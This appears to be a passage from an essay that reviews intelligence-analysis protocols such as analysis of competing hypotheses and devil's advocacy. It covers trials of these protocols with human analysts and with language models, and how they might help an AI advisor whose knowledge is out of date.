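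Officials may be more cautious still. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how British analysts should tell ministers and senior officials about intelligence produced with AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work. The researchers interviewed or held discussions with 30 people and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials received invented results from an AI system during a simulated threat to an election.

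The officials examined the AI's results much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Some asked how the system's developers had trained and tested it, and another participant "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". The exercise can't show how much the label "AI" changed their behaviour, because it had no comparison group and the officials knew that researchers were watching. But it suggests that a technical warning can leave some readers unable to act.

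Hughes and colleagues recommend giving everyone a plain judgement, and technical details to those who ask. British analysts already use a scale of probability words, the Probability Yardstick, and separately rate their confidence. The researchers propose that analysts combine an AI model's accuracy and its past consistency into one "statistical confidence" rating, which would help them choose both the probability word and their own confidence rating.

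This would keep the report readable, but a single rating for a model could hide outdated assumptions. A model may have been accurate and consistent for years because the world had not changed. Its rating would then stay high for some time after a regime change, even though its answers about the new regime were wrong. Similarly, Zeira's correct forecast in May 1973 made his October forecast seem more reliable than it was. Analysts could reduce this risk by also giving the age of the information behind each important claim.

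## Trials of analysts' protocols, with people and with models

A date or a probability word changes how an advisor states its conclusion. Intelligence services have also tried to change how analysts reach conclusions, by giving them written procedures called structured analytic techniques. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, a 2004 American law made these techniques compulsory, and other Western countries introduced similar reforms. The services adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, with little testing. Developers can now try them on language models too, since a written procedure is easy to put in a prompt.

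### Four protocols

A key assumptions check looks for the beliefs on which a judgement depends. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Write down the current judgement.
2. List everything that has to be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention.
3. Ask why each assumption should be true, and whether it might have been true once but no longer.
4. Sort the assumptions into well supported, reasonable and fragile ones.
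5. Work out what would follow if a fragile assumption were wrong, and look for evidence about it.

An analyst who chooses indicators in advance commits herself to predictions. She describes two or more possible futures, such as a government surviving the year or falling. For each one, she lists events she would expect to happen and events she would expect not to happen. She drops any event that is about equally likely in every future, sets dates for checking the rest, and records what has happened by each date. She has to write the list first because, after an event such as a general strike, it is easy to decide that it was to be expected.

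In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to build the strongest case against the prevailing judgement. The advocate questions whether the sources are reliable, looks for evidence that should exist but is missing, and attacks the reasoning. The original analysts then either revise their judgement or explain why they have kept it.

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is the most elaborate of these protocols. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from collecting support for one favoured explanation. It has eight steps:

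1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Go along each row and rate how consistent the item is with every hypothesis.
4. Remove items that fit all the hypotheses equally well.
5. For each hypothesis, add up only the ratings that count against it. The hypothesis with the least against it ranks first.
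6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few important items turned out to be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the leading one.
8. List future events that would change the conclusion.

Heuer's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

### A reported capture in the matrix

Suppose a user tells an AI advisor that a head of state has been captured. The advisor's stored knowledge ends 15 months earlier, but it can search the web. It considers three hypotheses: the capture happened, the story is a hoax, or someone is testing the advisor with invented news. The ratings below are illustrative and run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

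| Evidence | It happened | Hoax | Test | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user reports the capture | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Stored knowledge contains nothing about it | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Some photographs of it are fakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | Barely |
| News agencies with reporters at the scene confirm it | 2 | −2 | 1 | Against a hoax |
| Both governments confirm it | 2 | −2 | 1 | Against a hoax |
| Pages on other subjects mention its effects, such as cancelled flights and a postponed football match | 2 | −1 | −2 | Against a test, and weakly against a hoax |
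| **Total of negative ratings** | **0** | **−5** | **−2** | |

Without the football match and the flights, the capture and the test would tie at 0. More agency reports would fit both explanations, but a tester is less likely to have rewritten the sports pages. The matrix is useful here because it can help the advisor look for evidence that distinguishes the two, when it might otherwise collect a tenth news report.

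An advisor with outdated assumptions would probably get the second row wrong. It might treat the capture's absence from its stored knowledge as strong evidence against the capture and enter −2, which would make the capture tie with the test again. Someone reading the matrix could spot the mistake, but nothing in the procedure corrects it.

The scoring has other weaknesses. If the news agencies are only quoting the two governments, the matrix counts one piece of evidence twice. It also leaves out how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. And it ignores supporting evidence, so a hypothesis that fits four items very well but conflicts strongly with a fifth (a score of −2) ranks below one that explains almost nothing but conflicts mildly with one item (−1). Counting only contrary evidence makes sense for a universal claim such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. Few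 claims in intelligence can be disproved this way; no single report, for example, could disprove that a country is building a nuclear weapon.

### Fifty British analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative trial of ACH. The researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average, to two groups. One group learned ACH in a half-day session and then had to use it, while the other used whatever method it liked.

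The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also received 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that shared each trait. By Bayes' theorem, he most probably belonged to the Conda (a 46% chance), who were 30% of the population. Anyone who ignored the population shares would have found the Acanda, who were only 5% of the population, about as likely as the Conda.

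| | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to changes | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The ACH group did more of what the method requires but was no more accurate. The population shares are the prior in this puzzle, and the method includes no guidance on using them, which probably explains why so few of its users did.

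The trained analysts also did not follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 relied solely on contrary evidence, as the fifth step requires. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider better because it wastes less information. They also cite earlier research in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH despite training and repeated instructions. The trial therefore shows how ACH performs in practice, but not how it would perform if analysts followed it fully.

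Eighteen of the ACH users completed the last step, naming a total of 68 indicators, or events to watch for. Of these, 22 would support the user's conclusion, 19 would count against it, and 27 could do either. An indicator that could point either way is of little use until someone specifies which outcome would be a surprise. The trial came no closer than this to testing indicators, but the result suggests that analysts need more help choosing them than a line in a procedure provides.

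After the task, the analysts gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the group without it. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The ACH users were much better at judging which facts were useful, but those who did this well were hardly more accurate than the rest of their group.

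Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' accuracy more than the training did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, although part of that gain was statistical smoothing that would also improve random answers. Software could make both corrections to a language model's forecasts if the model is asked for probabilities.

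Real intelligence problems are much messier than this puzzle. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which fails on complete and reliable information is unlikely to do better when information is incomplete or unreliable. This is a good reply about accuracy. But the analysts had no favourite tribe when they started, so the puzzle gave ACH little opportunity to loosen an existing belief, which is what Heuer designed it to do.

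### Evidence that changes direction

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, or to interpret new evidence in its favour. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 24 people that tested for this bias more directly. The evidence first pointed to one hypothesis and later to another. ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced ones, who had shown less of it to begin with. ACH did not seem to make participants more willing to switch hypotheses.

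That last result is the most relevant to regime change, because the participants' first view was reasonable when they formed it and later evidence went against it. But 24 people are too few to settle the question, and some of the comparison group may have used ACH because they already knew it.

Another experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to Britain's intelligence services, using a scenario adapted from the American intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias, and it didn't reduce the influence of the order in which they received the evidence. The experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. Suspicion of deception influenced participants' judgements of credibility more than any other factor. This resembles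 Gemini 3's response to the headlines that Karpathy showed it.

*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) found no bias that the method could correct. Participants paid more attention to evidence that might clear the suspect, whether or not they were assigned ACH. Again, those assigned the method failed to apply it properly.

Across six published experiments, ACH as a whole did little or nothing to improve the quality of judgements and may have done some harm, although parts of it might be useful. Other training can still help. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) found that a training module lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. Among other things, the module taught forecasters to start from how often similar events have happened,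 a step that most ACH users skipped in the tribe puzzle. The tournaments and the puzzle were very different tasks, so the two results do not directly compare the methods.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether a devil's advocate has the same effect as a real dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design of one of her experiments. Each participant discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive, and learned that two other members of the group also favoured a low amount. Another member either agreed or argued for a high amount. In some groups, this dissenter appeared to be giving a true opinion, and in others the experimenter had openly asked the person to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the messages in advance, so the arguments were identical.

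Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly listed more reasons for their original view, while sincere dissent led people to consider other possibilities. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) followed this up by counting and grading the solutions that groups proposed. They also varied whether the group knew the advocate's real opinion, and whether that opinion matched the assigned role. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any kind of devil's advocate.

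In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that a group cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A second reason may be that people are right to treat sincere and assigned dissent differently. When a colleague who knows the subject sincerely disagrees, her disagreement is itself evidence that the case is weaker than it looked. An assigned advocate would disagree however strong the case was, so only the content of the arguments counts as evidence. The same applies to a model told to attack its own answer.

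Assigned dissent can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions, but took longer, than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which members debate a plan against a fully developed alternative. An analyst with an outdated conception needs better assumptions. However, the study compared two forms of organised dissent, so it does not show how much either improved on ordinary discussion.

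### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel's Military Intelligence has had a permanent devil's advocate unit since the reforms that followed the Agranat Commission. The small unit questions the research division's assumptions and argues for unlikely scenarios. The colonel who leads it reports directly to the head of Military Intelligence, so the analysts whose work he criticises can't block his papers.

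On 21 and 26 September 2023, less than three weeks before the Hamas attack, the unit wrote to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government to warn of a possible attack. Up to this point, the protocol had worked as intended. Unlike Siman-Tov's memoranda in 1973, the warnings circulated outside the unit, but they did not change the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred.

The unit's role may have made its warnings easier to discount. In 2008 its head said that its assessments had not often proved right. One exception was in 2000, when other analysts expected a major conflict after Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon. The unit predicted that Hezbollah, the armed movement there, would keep the border quiet, which it mostly did until 2006. A low success rate is normal for people whose job is to defend unlikely scenarios, but it weakens each warning. Suppose such a unit warns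 before 90% of attacks but also in 60% of quiet months. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises a 5% chance of attack to about 7%.

That calculation assumes the reader notices only that the unit has objected again. A reader who examined the evidence in the letters might have reached a much higher figure. A service could help by recording which warnings the unit's staff believe and which they make because someone has to.

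### A number puzzle for models

Confirmation bias can also affect which evidence a reasoner looks for. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and let them test other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested sets that fitted, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so they kept hearing "yes" and became surer of a wrong answer. The people whose first announced answer was right had tested 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

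Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to eight language models. They tested three of these both with and without reasoning, making eleven set-ups, and each set-up played 80 games of up to 45 turns. Ten of the eleven had ratios below 0.7, so the models mostly ran tests that fitted their guess. Set-ups with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

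The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. With "Think in opposites", the model had to pick a property of its last test and reverse it. With "Dual goal", it had to find two rules at once, one for the sets that fitted and one for those that did not, so a set that did not fit the first rule no longer counted as a failure. The table shows averages of the published success rates.

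| | Plain prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but this figure matches only the set-ups with reasoning. Without reasoning, the dual goal made results slightly worse. Reasoning alone didn't remove the bias. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of puzzles instead of 33%, but its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

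Testing a guess with examples that fit it is sometimes useful, because such an example can disprove the guess if the true rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, for which it is more useful to test examples that don't fit the guess, so their prompts might help less with other problems.

The researchers also trained models on transcripts from the "think in opposites" games, so that they would do this without the prompt. The benefit carried over to some extent to a puzzle about which objects switch on a machine, and also to a set of difficult mathematics problems on which the model could try again after being told its answer was wrong. An 8-billion-weight model eventually solved 60% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33% before the training. The gain for a 32-billion-weight model was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

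These are the clearest improvements that any of the protocols has produced in a model. But the beliefs were only a few minutes old, and the hidden rules never changed. A prompt like this might well lead an advisor to search for news that contradicts its stored answer. The experiment did not test whether the advisor would then believe the news, because the feedback always came from a referee the model had no reason to doubt.

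### Intelligence techniques as written skills

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned 12 techniques from the analysts' handbook into "skills", or instructions for models, including ACH, an assumptions check and devil's advocacy. They gave 15 models 988 sets of facts from scientific papers, company filings, computer failures and accident investigations, with the experts' conclusions removed. Each model proposed hypotheses worth investigating, once directly and once after choosing and applying some of the skills. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into ratings. In a separate check, the judging model's ranking of the models agreed closely with that of human experts.

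The skills improved nine models and made six worse, and their average effect was almost zero. The effects ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model without them, to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest. For comparison, about 345 points separated the best entry from the worst.

The average combines gains in some subjects with losses in others. In the published ratings, the skills raised scores by about 25 points on average for finance, computer failures and accidents, where 11 of the 15 models improved, and lowered them by about the same amount in the three scientific fields. This is possibly because many of the techniques are meant to generate alternatives, and the scientific tasks asked for a single hypothesis while the others allowed several. Intelligence work is more like investigating an accident than writing a research proposal, so the techniques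 may suit the kind of problem they came from.

Zhong and colleagues also found that some models gave several plausible explanations in their analysis, then dropped most of them from the final answer, a fault they call candidate compression. The review of 5 October 1973 similarly left out the disagreement among the specialists. A developer could reduce the problem by requiring the final answer to list every hypothesis that the analysis did not rule out.

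Because the models chose their own combinations of skills, the results can't show which technique helped. The ratings also reflect how good the hypotheses looked to a judge, not whether they were true or whether a model had stopped relying on an outdated assumption.

### Analysts who work with AI

Many analysts will use these protocols alongside an AI model, which may influence them before they start. A researcher at the US National Intelligence University argued in June 2026 that AI affects how analysts frame a problem as well as how they answer it. Analysts may give AI too much weight because its prose sounds confident, and may accept its text uncritically under time pressure. AI may also draw them all towards the most common interpretation. She recommends labelling AI contributions and recording the prompts, keeping devil's advocacy and other human dissent mandatory, and consulting several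 models.

These are reasonable concerns, but she offers no measurements of how often they arise. Dhami and colleagues mention one experiment that bears on convergence, with nine groups of three students. Every group showed confirmation bias, and the bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. All the groups used a shared version of ACH, so the method did not remove the bias, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether it reduced it. Analysts who begin by asking the same chatbot may also hold similar beliefs before they discuss anything.

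*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) recommends that analysts treat models' outputs as data points to compare with one another, not as finished intelligence. The paper was written for the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre in Britain, and draws on published research and interviews. It warns that a model's training data may not include recent political shifts, and that outdated information can reinforce an analyst's bias. The system it proposes would retrain its models continuously.

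The advice to compare outputs is sound if the outputs are independent. But Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent votes, so an analyst who counts five agreeing chatbots as five sources will be overconfident. Balakrishnan and colleagues also suggest that generative AI could help analysts whose mindset conflicts with new data, because it is less prone to human biases. The number puzzles give some reason to doubt this, since the models showed much the same preference for confirming tests as Wason's participants.

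### Where each protocol deals with an old prior

The key assumptions check is the only one of the four protocols in which analysts ask directly whether something used to be true and no longer is. Software could make that question more precise for an AI advisor by attaching a date and a rate of change to each assumption. Suppose the advisor's guidance to an importer depends on a tariff it last saw 14 months ago, and such tariffs change every two years on average. By the formula that Elbadry and colleagues used, the chance that the tariff has changed is 1 − e^(−14/24), or about 44%, so the advisor should look it up before answering. This would not help with an assumption that was never listed. The trials of ACH and devil's advocacy also did not include the key assumptions check on its own.

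Indicators can counter under-updating, for the same reason that Devlin and Jervis recommended explicit predictions. They are less reliable against a stale prior, because the person choosing the indicators may still hold that prior. An Israeli officer in 1973 might have chosen the delivery of long-range bombers as his main indicator of war. For an AI advisor, a developer also has to keep the list of indicators and the record of events in storage outside the model, and supply both each time the advisor is used.

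A devil's advocate can challenge an old assumption only if he has some reason to suspect it. A model that argues against its own answer may object fluently to everything except the outdated fact, so a model with a later training cutoff, or a person who follows the news, would make a better advocate.

ACH mostly documents an outdated prior. Its matrix has no place for starting probabilities, so an advisor using it could judge an unexpected event more fairly than an advisor with a very low prior would. But it would treat every wild rumour the same way, and the old belief can still affect the ratings in each row. A developer could add the starting probabilities, replace the consistency ratings with likelihood ratios and count supporting evidence too. The result would be close to Bayes' theorem, and the trials of ACH would no longer be much evidence of how well the modified method works.
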